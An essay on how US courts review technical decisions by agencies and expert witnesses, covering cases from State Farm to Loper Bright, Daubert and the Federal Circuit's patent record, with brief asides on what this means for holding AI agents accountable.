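To make a rule, an agency usually publishes a proposal, collects comments and evidence from the public, and issues the final rule with an explanation. These documents form the record, and a court reviewing the rule normally considers nothing else. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires the court to set aside a rule that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful.

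The leading case on this test is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the government ordered carmakers to phase in airbags or automatic seatbelts, which protect people who never buckle up. The vehicle safety regulator estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. By 1981, however, carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of new cars, mostly of a type that owners could easily detach permanently. The regulator decided that the requirement might achieve little for its cost of about $1 billion and repealed it.

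The Court said that a rule is normally arbitrary if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to pass for expert judgment. Under this test, which lawyers call hard look review, judges check whether the agency considered the evidence and explained its choice, without deciding whether the choice was best.

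All nine justices agreed that the regulator had to explain why it had not simply required airbags. The regulator still considered airbags effective, but its explanation did not discuss requiring them, an omission that judges could notice without engineering knowledge. Lawyers defending the repeal suggested reasons, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars, but the Court refused to consider reasons that the regulator had not itself given.

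The justices split 5 to 4 over automatic seat belts. In surveys, drivers whose cars had automatic belts used them more than twice as often as other drivers used manual ones. The regulator doubted that other drivers would do the same, because it considered these drivers untypical and their cars would not start unless the belt was fastened. The majority left that judgment to the regulator but came close to doing the analysis itself when it faulted the regulator for ignoring inertia. An automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it, so people who buckled up only sometimes might leave it attached. The four dissenters thought the regulator had explained itself well enough.

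The government later required automatic protection in all new cars, phased in from September 1986, according to a U.S. Department of Justice brief.

### A prediction about buried nuclear waste

Eighteen days before *State Farm*, the Supreme Court decided *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear plants, has to consider the waste that each plant will produce. To avoid repeating the same argument in every licensing case, it compiled a table of the resources used and pollution released in supplying a typical reactor with fuel for a year and disposing of the waste. It assumed that the most dangerous waste would go into a repository in a salt bed several hundred meters underground, and it entered zero for releases after the repository closed.

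The commission acknowledged that a geological fault, a meteor strike or human digging might let water into a repository, and that the water might carry radioactive material out. It thought this unlikely, partly because salt tends to close up again, and it called the evidence that it would find a suitable site "tentative but favorable". Its staff had modeled the flow of contaminated water from a failed repository and found the consequences insignificant. But the boards that decided on individual licenses had to assume zero release and could not weigh the uncertainty themselves. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, struck the rule down for that reason.

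The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8 to 0. It reasoned that the zero served a limited purpose, because the commission was not using the table to choose a site or a method of disposal. The table also overstated other releases by assuming that all the radioactive gases in the fuel would escape before the repository closed. Finally, the commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a court "must generally be at its most deferential".

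Baltimore Gas supports less deference than that last phrase suggests. The environmental group that sued did not dispute the prediction that the repository would probably contain the waste, so the courts never ruled on it. The courts disagreed only about how the commission had handled the chance of being wrong, and the justices could largely settle that by reading its explanation. A judge would need much more physics to decide whether the overstated gas releases were large enough to offset a later leak. Commissioner Gilinsky thought the commission should openly address whether to license reactors at all, given the waste problem, instead of hiding its answer "behind a table of numbers".

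### A scientific judgment that failed

The commission lost in the D.C. Circuit's *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012), although the judges quoted the "most deferential" standard from *Baltimore Gas*. In 1984 the commission had predicted that a repository would open by 2007–2009, and in 1990 it changed the date to 2025. It later replaced the date with a finding that a repository would be available "when necessary", but by 2012 the country had no prospective site. The commission had also found that plants could safely store used fuel on site for 60 years after their licenses expired, up from 30.

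The court found three gaps in the analysis. The commission had not examined what would happen if no repository ever opened. It had inferred that future leaks from storage pools would be harmless because past leaks had been, without ruling out that the past leaks were harmless only by luck. It had concluded that a fire in a pool was very unlikely, but had not considered how much harm a fire would do.

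The court's objection about fires rests on arithmetic, because a low probability of fire does not show that the expected cost is low unless the damage is also estimated. If the yearly chance of a fire is one in a million (an invented figure) and a fire would cost $10 billion, the expected cost is $10,000 a year. If a fire would cost $1 trillion, the expected cost is $1 million a year. The judges could see this without knowing how a fuel pool catches fire, and they did not say that the pools were dangerous.

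The NRC's *Waste Confidence* page reports that the commission stopped all licensing that relied on the rejected decision. It then produced a new analysis, which the D.C. Circuit (2016) upheld.

These rulings suggest that hard look review is good at catching omissions and bad inferences. A more capable AI agent would probably make fewer such mistakes, and if it expected a court to review its reasons, it could discuss every option and consequence a judge might think of. Its remaining errors would more likely be in the physics, where courts are most deferential. The rule against later justifications would hold the company that runs the agent to the reasons the agent recorded at the time, which could still be useful, but only if those were the agent's real reasons.

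### Bazelon and Leventhal on how much science judges should learn

Two judges disagreed about the proper method of review in Ethyl Corp. v. EPA (1976). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had ordered a gradual reduction of lead in gasoline because it believed exhaust fumes endangered health, especially that of city children. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline*, a panel of the D.C. Circuit struck the rule down, partly for insufficient evidence. The full court then reheard the case and upheld the rule.

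The evidence was mixed. A study of seven US cities found no significant link between lead levels in a city's air and in its residents' blood. The EPA discounted this comparison because people in different cities took in different amounts of lead from other sources, such as food. It relied instead on comparisons within each metropolitan area, where urban residents consistently had more lead in their blood than suburban ones. In an experiment, volunteer prisoners breathed air with about twice as much lead as the air in the most polluted urban areas, and their average blood lead level nearly doubled in 18 weeks. The D.C. Circuit majority reviewed each study and the manufacturers' objections, but asked only whether the EPA had a rational basis for its reading of each study.

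Chief Judge Bazelon agreed with the result but thought it "dangerously unreliable" for "technically illiterate judges" to review scientific evidence. He expected judges on each side to give plausible but simplistic accounts of the data, as he believed the first panel had done. He wanted courts to focus on procedure, so that agencies would expose their evidence and reasoning to criticism from scientists and the public.

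Judge Leventhal replied that Congress gives agencies broad powers because courts will check how agencies use them. Judges must therefore learn enough of the subject to follow an agency's reasoning, as they do in patent cases, but should not decide the technical questions themselves. In his view, the first panel understood the science well enough but misunderstood its role. He would rather have no review than "a charade" in which judges approve reasoning they have not understood. He noted that Congress might turn to specialized courts if the technical difficulties grew too great.

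Bazelon's approach relied mainly on courts imposing extra procedures on agencies. In Vermont Yankee (1978), an earlier round of the nuclear waste dispute, the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot impose more procedures than the law requires. The D.C. Bar credits Leventhal as mainly responsible for other requirements, that agencies disclose the data behind a rule and answer significant comments. State Farm is nearer to Leventhal's position because the Court closely examined the regulator's reasons.

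Bazelon's and Leventhal's approaches both depend on capable critics. In Ethyl, lead manufacturers had their own scientists and strong financial reasons to find flaws in the EPA's case, so the judges could compare the agency's reasoning with the best available objections. If scientists did not understand an AI agent's work, Bazelon's scientific community could not criticize it effectively, and Leventhal's well-prepared judge would not know which questions to ask. Other AI systems might supply the objections, though they may share the agent's mistakes.

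### Whether judicial review slows agencies down

Critics of hard look review argue that it makes agencies slow and defensive. An agency that fears losing in court may commission more studies than it needs, answer every comment at length or give up on a useful rule. This resembles the model of partly visible effort, in which an agency does more of the work that its overseer can see.

Long proceedings are easy to find, but the cases below do not show that courts caused the delay. The Environmental Law Reporter (1983) counted more than ten years of rulemaking and litigation before the Baltimore Gas decision. The requirement at issue in State Farm went through about 60 official notices, but three transportation secretaries changed the policy on automatic protection between 1976 and 1981, and Congress also intervened. Courts can also hurry an agency. In 1973, D.C. Circuit judges gave the EPA 30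 days to finish its lead rule, and one of the dissenters in Ethyl blamed that deadline for the rule's flaws.

Systematic studies have reached different conclusions about how judicial review affects rulemaking. Mashaw and Harfst's *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) argues that defeats in court pushed the vehicle regulator away from writing safety standards and toward recalling defective cars, which was easier to defend. Yackee and Yackee's *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) found only weak and mixed evidence of a broader slowdown in federal rulemaking. Both could be right, because a few heavily contested programs can stall while most rulemaking continues normally. Counts of rules also leave out those that agencies never propose.

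### Deference on law and deference on facts

Courts have also deferred to agencies on what statutes mean. In *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the EPA's decision to treat a whole plant, instead of each piece of equipment in it, as a "source" of air pollution. Under the resulting rule, known as Chevron deference, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they preferred another.

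Hammond (2024), in *Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright*, observes that courts use the word "expertise" to mean several things, including familiarity with a statute, judgment about policy and competence in science. An agency's greater expertise is a good reason for judges to defer to it on science, but a weaker reason to defer on what a statute means, since interpreting statutes is part of a judge's ordinary work.

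The U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended Chevron deference. Herring boat owners had challenged a rule that made them pay up to $710 a day for onboard observers, and lower courts had upheld the government's reading of the fisheries statute. The Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to decide questions of law for themselves. By contrast, it said, the Act sets deferential standards for reviewing agencies' policymaking and factfinding, so State Farm and Baltimore Gas still apply. Judges may also give an agency's reading of a statute as much weight as its reasoning deserves, a practice called Skidmore respect after a 1944 case.

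A year later the Court strengthened deference on facts in environmental reviews. A federal board had produced a 3,600-page report before approving a railway in Utah, according to The New York Times' *Supreme Court Curbs Scope of Environmental Reviews* (2025). The D.C. Circuit ruled that the board should have considered more of the project's foreseeable effects, including those of separate projects at either end of the supply chain. The Supreme Court reversed 8–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds Broad Agency Discretion* (2025) quotes the Court's instruction to give agencies "substantial deference" on the scope and contents of such reports.

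Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the old standard, modified it or announced a new one. The result was no surprise, since the Supreme Court has never ruled for a challenger under the environmental review statute, as lawyers at the Pacific Legal Foundation point out in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). Challengers like those in the 2012 nuclear waste case will now find it harder to win by pointing to something an agency left out, but they could still argue that a fire in a plant's own fuel pool is an effect of licensing that plant, not of a separate project.

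### Mixed questions in the lower courts

Many disputes mix law and fact because the court has to decide whether particular facts fit a statutory term. In the 1940s, for example, the Supreme Court deferred to a labor board's finding that newsboys were "employees", but it did not defer consistently in such cases. Since Loper Bright, much depends on whether Congress left the decision to the agency, for example by telling it to do what is "appropriate and necessary". If so, the court checks only that the agency stayed within the statute's limits and acted reasonably.

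The Center for Progressive Reform's *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* examined 91 cases from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright*. Agencies' readings of the law prevailed in 57 percent of them, but the rate varied widely depending on how the court resolved the case.

| How the court resolved the case | Cases | Agency's reading upheld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An earlier ruling under Chevron settled the meaning | 5 | 5 (100%) |
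| The statute was unambiguous | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| Congress had given the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The court chose the best reading itself | 49 | 27 (55%) |
| All | 91 | 52 (57%) |

(The center prints 4 of 19 as 19 percent.)

Lower courts disagree about when to use Skidmore respect. Some treat it as optional, some treat it as compulsory, and some reserve it for agency readings that depend on facts within the agency's expertise, which the Supreme Court described in Loper Bright as especially informative. Courts mentioned the Skidmore factors in only 15 of the 49 cases in which they chose the best reading themselves, and they upheld the agency in 8 of those 15.

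Courts still give strong deference to agencies' technical predictions. If a statute leaves a scientific judgment to an agency, the agency can benefit from both that delegation and deferential review of the prediction itself. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *When is Expertise Based Deference Warranted* (2025) notes that decisions involving a high level of technical expertise receive the greatest deference under the arbitrary-and-capricious test.

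### What agencies' success rates can show

The best-known figures from before Loper Bright come from a 2017 study by Barnett and Walker, which examined 1,558 agency interpretations and found that appeals courts upheld 71 percent. The Center for Progressive Reform reports the study's figures as 77.4 percent when courts applied Chevron and 56 percent when they applied Skidmore. The Center's own figure of 57 percent therefore looks like a sharp fall. If its 91 cases were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way, too small to explain the drop.

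But the two samples may contain different kinds of cases. The center, which campaigns for stronger regulation, counted only decisions that engaged substantively with Loper Bright. Some of its cases depended on the meaning of phrases such as "crime of child abuse", where scientific expertise matters little. It also counted a win for the agency whenever the court accepted the agency's reading, even if the court struck down the rule for another reason.

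Success rates under different doctrines are also hard to compare because judges help decide which doctrine applies. A judge who already thinks an agency is wrong can call the statute unambiguous, and one who thinks the agency is right can find that Congress gave it discretion. The gap between 21 and 89 percent may partly reflect how judges justify conclusions they have already reached.

Agencies and their opponents also adapt to the law, so agencies can win a larger share of cases even when courts become less deferential. Suppose courts uphold 90 of 100 cautious interpretations and 50 of 100 bold ones, giving agencies a success rate of 70 percent. Courts then become stricter and uphold only 80 percent of cautious interpretations and 30 percent of bold ones. If agencies change nothing, their success rate falls to 55 percent. If they stop issuing bold interpretations, it rises to 80 percent.

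Stiglitz, in *Deference Realities* (2026), tries to allow for such changes. He used language models to analyze about 500,000 published decisions from the Supreme Court and the federal appeals courts since 1875, checked the models' results against experts' labels, and calculated best and worst cases for effects he could not measure. He found no consistent link between the deference doctrine in force and agencies' success in court. He suggests that judges may have too little time to examine most cases closely, and that in the few they care about, any doctrine is flexible enough for them to reach the result they want. His data mostly predate Loper Bright and concern agencies' readings of statutes, so they provide little evidence about hard look review of scientific predictions.

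In *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review*, Miles and Sunstein (2008) found that, under hard look review, judges appointed by Democratic presidents were more likely to strike down conservative agency decisions than liberal ones, and that Republican appointees did the reverse. Appeals courts assign cases to judges largely at random, so changes in which cases people bring cannot easily explain this pattern. It suggests that this kind of review leaves room for judges' politics to affect the outcome, though it does not show which judges were right.

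None of these studies had experts re-examine the agencies' decisions, as doctors re-examined malpractice files. A high success rate in court could therefore mean that agencies are usually right, or that judges cannot tell when agencies are wrong.

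## How courts borrow knowledge from expert witnesses

When judges review an agency's decision, they can read the agency's written reasons. A lawsuit over a drug or a collapsed bridge usually has no such explanation, so each side hires experts to supply the knowledge that the judge and jury lack.

In 1901 Learned Hand, who later decided *The T. J. Hooper*, pointed out that jurors must choose between experts who contradict each other, even though jurors need an expert "just because they are incompetent for such a task" (quoted in Haack, 2001, *An Epistemologist in the Bramble-Bush*).

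Courts once made more use of specialized juries and neutral, court-appointed experts. *Expertise on Trial* (Dillon, 2018) describes how experts hired by the parties displaced them in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. By 1858 the U.S. Supreme Court was complaining that litigants could get any number of opposite opinions from professed experts.

Letting the parties hire the experts also hides how many experts hold each view. Suppose nine of every ten toxicologists would reject a claim that some chemical causes cancer. A lawyer who consults 20 of them has about an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one who supports the claim. The jury then hears one expert on each side, as if the field were evenly split.

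### Brewer's argument

The legal philosopher Scott Brewer developed Hand's puzzle into a full argument in his 1998 paper *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process*. He imagines twelve non-mathematicians deciding whether a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is correct after listening to two groups of mathematicians who disagree about it. (A computer can now check a formal proof line by line, but not an opinion about the cause of a cancer.) His argument runs roughly as follows.

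1. Non-experts cannot judge the substance of the experts' reasons, so they have to rely on indirect signs of who is right.
2. Demeanor is a poor sign, because a persuasive manner has no particular connection to the truth.
3. Coherence helps a little. A layperson can notice that an expert has contradicted himself, but most errors, such as a misuse of statistics, are not that obvious.
4. Credentials raise the question of who vouches for the people who award them. Even if that has an answer, both sides can often find well-qualified experts.
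5. So when the competing experts are sincere and about equally qualified, a non-expert will on average choose no better than by tossing a coin.
6. A verdict reached in this way is illegitimate even if it happens to be correct, because litigants are entitled to a decision that rests on good reasons. Brewer calls this entitlement "intellectual due process".

A track record would be a better sign where laypeople can check it. Anyone can see whether an eclipse happened when an astronomer said it would. But an expert who testifies about what caused a past injury seldom learns whether the testimony was right.

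Dillon accepts most of the argument but thinks the problem of who vouches for credentials is manageable, since degrees and respected journals work well enough in practice. The harder problem is that experts on both sides have these credentials. Brewer's conclusion also applies only when the experts are evenly matched.

Malpractice verdicts suggest that juries can do better than chance, even though both sides normally call doctors. In the 2006 study by Studdert and colleagues, patients won far more often at trial in cases where reviewers found an error. Perhaps strong cases attract better experts, so jurors learn something from who is willing to testify.

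In *The Consensus Rule*, Cheng (2022) agrees that laypeople cannot make expert judgments and proposes that courts follow the consensus of the relevant experts instead. In the toxicology example, the jury would learn that the field was split nine to one. But a consensus rule would have protected radical mastectomy for decades, and courts could not apply it to a decision by an AI agent that no group of experts has studied.

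### Daubert and Rule 702

US judges try to keep unreliable testimony from reaching the jury, a task known as gatekeeping. The older test comes from Frye v. United States (1923), in which a murder defendant wanted to use the results of an early lie detector. The appeals court excluded them because the method had not gained "general acceptance" among experts in the field. Under this test, judges could leave it to scientists to decide whether a method was reliable, but they still had to decide which scientists' acceptance counted.

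In Daubert v. Merrell Dow (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to assess the reliability of an expert's method themselves. They should consider whether a test could prove the theory wrong (falsifiability), what the method's error rate is, whether other scientists have reviewed the work, and whether the field generally accepts it. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected that this would turn judges into "amateur scientists."

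Two later cases extended the Daubert rule. In General Electric v. Joiner (1997), an electrician who smoked blamed his lung cancer partly on PCBs, chemicals used in transformers. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude his experts because the studies they cited did not support their conclusions. It also told appeals courts to overturn such rulings only for an abuse of discretion, so appeals judges now defer to trial judges who may know no more science than they do. Kumho Tire v. Carmichael (1999) applied Daubert to engineers and other technical experts.

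Daubert seems to have changed the outcomes of these disputes less than its fame suggests. Dillon cites a RAND study of 399 rulings, which found that judges excluded more experts from 1993 to 1997 and fewer after that. Most other studies found no lasting change in how much expert evidence judges admit, although lawyers now challenge experts more often.

Many courts went on treating a weak factual basis as something for the jury to weigh. An amendment to Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony, addressed this from December 1, 2023. It states explicitly that the side offering an expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. (A proposed Rule 707 would put some machine-generated evidence through the same test.)

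In EcoFactor v. Google, decided on May 21, 2025, the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, enforced the requirement that expert testimony have a factual basis. A jury had found that Google infringed a patent on smart thermostats and awarded $20,019,300, according to Schwabe's *EcoFactor, Inc. v. Google LLC*. Sterne Kessler's *EcoFactor, Inc. v. Google LLC* explains that EcoFactor's expert had derived a per-unit royalty from the company's settlements with three competitors. The trial judge gave no reasons for admitting the expert's opinion.

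The full court ordered a new trial on damages by 8 votes to 2. White & Case's *Federal Circuit tightens standard for patent damages experts* notes that the majority included Judge Lourie, who had earlier voted to uphold the verdict. The expert had testified that the settlements showed that the industry accepted his rate. Fed Circuit Blog quotes the court's finding that this opinion was not "based upon sufficient facts or data". The judges could discover this flaw by reading three contracts, which is ordinary work for lawyers, but it would have been much harder for them to catch an unsound opinion about how the thermostat works.

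### Whether judges recognize bad science

Gatowski and colleagues (2001) asked 400 state judges about the Daubert factors. As Dillon reports, 88 percent called falsifiability useful, but only 6 percent gave answers that showed a clear understanding of it. For error rates, 91 percent called them useful and 4 percent showed a clear understanding. Another 35 percent clearly misunderstood falsifiability and 10 percent clearly misunderstood error rates, while the remaining answers were unclear. The judges could ask the interviewer for definitions, but only one asked what an error rate was.

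Judges may not recognize flawed research when they decide whether to admit expert testimony. Working with a colleague, the psychologist Margaret Kovera, who reviews three decades of research in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, gave judges descriptions of an expert's study of sexual harassment. Some versions had a flaw, such as a missing control group, but the flaws made no difference to whether the judges would admit the testimony. Of the lawyers who read the same materials, 95 percent said they would try to exclude the expert, however good the study was.

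A newer survey is somewhat more encouraging. It covered 164 judges from 39 states, according to CSAFE (2025), a US research center for forensic statistics. CSAFE's *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (2021) reports that the judges underestimated the error rates of most forensic methods, but by much less than laypeople and lawyers do. Judges with more training also reported excluding more evidence. All 164 judges had attended programs at the National Judicial College, so they may know more than the average judge. Even so, they recalled forensic evidence in 37.4 percent of their past cases and hearings on whether to admit it in only 14.7 percent.

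### Whether jurors do, and whether cross-examination helps

The Supreme Court expected cross-examination and opposing experts to expose bad science that got past the judge. Jurors notice some flaws without this help. *I Spy with My Little Eye* (McAuliff and Duckworth, 2010) reports an experiment with 223 people eligible for jury service. Participants rated a study lower if it had no control group, but not if it had a confound or allowed the experimenter's expectations to influence the results. Kovera's review suggests that the Court's safeguards work only in some circumstances.

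| Safeguard | Effect on mock jurors |
| --- | --- |
| Cross-examination about a missing control group | Helped them see the problem |
| Cross-examination about a study that measured the wrong thing | No help |
| Cross-examination about an unreliable psychological test | No help |
| Opposing expert | Made them doubt both experts |
| Opposing expert with a visual demonstration of the flaws | Helped them see the problem |

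Gatekeeping can also make jurors less careful. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* quotes a 2019 paper on research in which mock jurors were less critical of scientific evidence in a trial than elsewhere. They apparently assumed that a judge had already checked it.

In *Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017), 32 six-person student juries deliberated on a case much like Joiner. One expert relied on a sound study of rats, and the other on a study with no control group or peer review. Only 13 juries agreed on the verdict that the sound study supported. The rest sided with the flawed study or failed to agree, although 80 percent of the jurors' comments about the experts concerned the content of their testimony. Individual jurors judged more accurately if a lawyer had questioned the weaker expert about his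 methods. The paper also reports that after deliberation jurors averaged about 17 on a scale where 22 meant complete confidence in the right verdict, which is hard to reconcile with so many juries failing to reach that verdict.

People may recognize stronger research without giving it more weight in a legal judgment. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026) showed participants short case descriptions with research that pointed toward the suspect's innocence. Participants trusted a study of about 1,000 people more than one of about 10, but the sample size did not change how guilty they thought the suspect was. The same was true of participants with doctorates. All participants read brief summaries and heard no lawyers or witnesses, so a real trial might produce a different result.

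### Experts who favor the side that hired them

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files for risk. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which would put the average prosecution expert above roughly 80 percent of the defense experts.

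The gap in real trials could be wider, because lawyers can also choose experts who already favor their side. Experts also aren't good at noticing their own bias. Murrie told Pacific Standard, in *Bias in the Court*, that participants who had received their scores still tended to think it was other kinds of experts who were vulnerable to bias.

Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 German psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child abuse case. Participants rated the child's statement as equally credible whichever side they worked for, but those working for the defense put more weight on evidence against it. A structured method for comparing hypotheses did not reduce this bias. Otzipka and Volbert also describe an earlier experiment that found no bias, and research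 in which bias appeared mainly when the evidence was ambiguous. Experts assessing an unusual decision by an AI agent would probably have a lot of room to favor their clients, because they would have no standard test to apply.

### Neutral experts, advisers and joint testimony

Rule 706 allows a federal judge to appoint an expert who works for neither side. In the toxicology example, an expert picked at random would hold the majority view nine times out of ten. Yet a Federal Judicial Center survey in the early 1990s found that only about one in five federal trial judges had ever appointed one. Judges generally regard presenting evidence as the parties' job, they may discover that they need help only shortly before trial, and someone has to pay the expert. *Epistemic Exceptionalism* (2019) adds that judges overestimate their abilities and so fail to see that they need advice.

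The best-known success of court-appointed experts came in lawsuits over silicone breast implants. A federal judge appointed four scientists in 1996, and in 1998 they reported that the evidence did not show that implants caused the immune-system diseases many women blamed on them. The effort made sense because thousands of suits raised the same question, but it would be hard to justify for a single injury. Neutral experts may also hold jurors' attention less well. Dillon cites an experiment in which mock jurors attended more closely to opposing experts than to one appointed by the court.

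A judge can instead appoint a technical adviser, who explains the subject, often in private, and usually doesn't testify. This suits a judge who decides without a jury, but the parties may never hear the advice and so cannot correct any errors in it.

Australian courts developed another method, also used in England, in which opposing experts testify together. The experts first write down where they agree and disagree, then answer the judge's questions side by side and challenge each other's answers. Judges who have tried it often report shorter hearings and clearer disagreements, though this does not show that judges reach the right answer more often. English civil courts can also make the parties share one expert, and their rules put an expert's duty to the court above any duty to the client. Putting the court first may do little about unconscious bias, since biased experts often think they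 are impartial.

Reformers want to bring more scientists into the courts. Brewer would give cases to judges with scientific training. Dillon would create an office of scientists within the federal courts to decide technical questions before trial and testify at trial. In *Overcoming Judicial Innumeracy*, Faigman proposes a form of peer review for courts.

All of these devices need at least one available and honest expert who understands the conduct in dispute. In Joiner, both sides could find toxicologists who understood the studies. Suppose instead that an AI agent designs a drug using reasoning that no toxicologist can follow, and the drug harms patients. Court-appointed toxicologists could still test the drug and check whether the company had reported its trials honestly. But even the best in the world would be in much the same position as Hand's jurors if they had to say whether the agent's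 design was careless.

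## Specialized courts and the Federal Circuit's patent record

Judges who rely on expert witnesses still have to decide which one to believe. A legal system can instead send technical cases to a court that hears little else, as Judge Leventhal thought Congress might one day do with challenges to agencies. The United States has sent patent appeals to such a court, the Federal Circuit, since 1982, and researchers have counted how often its judges disagree with the generalist judges in the lower courts.

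### Why Congress created the court

Before the Federal Circuit was created in 1982, regional appeals courts heard patent appeals and differed greatly in how they treated patents. Businesses complained that rulings were unpredictable. Pauline Newman, later a judge on the new court, wrote that this uncertainty had placed "a cloud on patent-based investment", as Semet (2019) recounts in *Specialized Trial Courts in Patent Litigation*.

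Congress responded by merging two older courts into the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. The new court hears patent appeals from every federal trial court, from the patent office and from the International Trade Commission, which can block infringing imports. Patents make up about a third of its docket. The rest includes cases on government contracts and veterans' benefits, and appeals from the tribunal for vaccine injuries.

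The Federal Circuit's judges specialize in patent law more than in science. *Are District Court Judges Equipped to Resolve Patent Cases?* (Moore, 2001) reports that only four of the court's twelve active judges had a technical background in 2001. (Moore, then a law professor who had trained as an electrical engineer, later became the court's chief judge.) Most of the judges' law clerks had studied science or engineering. But even a judge who was once a chemist spends much of the year on cases about software and machinery.

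### What a patent claim is

A patent ends with numbered sentences, called claims, that define what other people may not make, use or sell. One patent on flexible eyeglass frames claimed a frame with "greater than 3% elasticity". This could mean that a bent frame recovers at least 3 percent of its shape, or that it recovers completely after being strained by more than 3 percent. A competitor's frame that springs back only partway might infringe the patent on the first reading but not on the second, so the judge's choice of reading often decides the case.

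Lawyers call this choice claim construction. The judge has to read the words as a person of ordinary skill in the field would. In one case, that person was an engineer who knew integrated circuits. The main evidence is the patent itself and the inventor's correspondence with the patent office. If these leave the meaning unclear, the judge can turn to dictionaries and expert witnesses.

In *Markman v. Westview Instruments* (1996), the Supreme Court gave the task of interpreting patent claims to judges instead of juries. The Federal Circuit then decided to review those interpretations de novo, meaning without deference.

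### How often the Federal Circuit disagreed

Moore collected every claim construction appeal from the day of the *Markman* decision to the end of 2000, including those that the Federal Circuit decided without an opinion. The 323 cases involved 496 disputed interpretations. The court rejected 28 percent of the interpretations. It found at least one wrong in 33 percent of the cases, and it overturned the judgment in 81 percent of those. Trial judges had misinterpreted ordinary words such as "between", "when" and "a", as well as technical phrases such as "memory selection second switch means".

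The pattern lasted for years. David Schwartz (2008), in *Practice Makes Perfect?*, used nearly the same method on 952 appeals.

| Study | Period | Cases with a term found wrong | Cases overturned for that reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moore (2001) | 1996–2000 | 33% | 27% |
| Moore's 2005 update | 1996–2003 | 37.5% | 29.7% |
| Schwartz (2008) | 1996–June 2007 | 38.2% | 29.7% |

The Federal Circuit almost never reviews an interpretation of a patent's claims until the trial court has finished the case, so reversal is expensive. In one dispute, a jury awarded Exxon $48 million, which the trial court doubled. The Federal Circuit then rejected both sides' readings of the patent, adopted one neither had proposed, and ruled against Exxon without a new trial. Schwartz quotes a trial judge who said "you might as well throw darts" about claim construction.

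### Whether trial judges learn

If the Federal Circuit knows how to read patents, trial judges should get better at it as the court corrects them. Schwartz tested this by grouping appeals by the number of earlier claim construction appeals from the same trial judge.

| Judge's earlier appeals | Appeals in group | Overturned for claim construction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 453 | 29.6% |
| 1 | 197 | 27.4% |
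| 2 | 106 | 30.2% |
| 3 | 56 | 28.6% |
| 4 | 30 | 50.0% |
| 5 or more | 72 | 27.8% |

The figures do not show that judges improve with experience, but they cannot rule it out. The margin of error for the most experienced group is about 10 percentage points either way, so its true rate could be below 20 percent. Few judges got much practice, since only thirty had five or more such appeals in eleven years.

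Schwartz offers three explanations. Patent language may have no determinate meaning, trial judges may be unable or unwilling to learn, or the Federal Circuit may teach badly. Schwartz's *Courting specialization* (2009) found no evidence that administrative judges at the International Trade Commission, who handle patents regularly, interpreted claims more accurately than ordinary trial judges, which weakens the second explanation.

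Congress tried to give trial judges more experience with patent cases anyway. In 2011 it set up the Patent Pilot Program, a ten-year experiment in fourteen districts. Judges could volunteer for patent cases, and colleagues who drew one could transfer it to them. A sponsor had told the House of Representatives that "practice makes perfect, or at least better", according to the journalist Ryan Davis.

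Semet examined cases filed in the program's first five years, several hundred of which led to a Federal Circuit ruling on patent law. The court reversed pilot judges about as often as other judges, even after she accounted for the legal issue, the stage of the case and the judge's experience. Those reversal rates could hide an improvement, since pilot judges were somewhat better at encouraging settlement, and if the easy cases settled, the remaining ones would have been harder. Reports by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, found that pilot judges' cases moved somewhat faster, but that the Federal Circuit affirmed most patent decisions whether or not a pilot judge had made them.

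Experience on the Federal Circuit itself did seem to help. Trial judges who had sat there as visitors were less likely to be reversed in some types of case. They may have learned patent law there, or learned to predict how its judges would rule. The court may also have invited judges it already trusted.

### Disagreement and error

A reversal shows that the Federal Circuit disagreed with the trial judge, but it does not prove that the judge erred. The eyeglass patent is an example. In 1996 a Federal Circuit panel approved the first reading of "greater than 3% elasticity", under which partial recovery was enough. In 1997, in a suit against a different company, another panel held that the trial judge had been wrong to adopt that reading. Both panels were unanimous and relied on the patent's text, drawings and history, and one judge sat on both. The second panel explained that the first had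 ruled at a preliminary stage, but Moore found no additional evidence that could account for the change.

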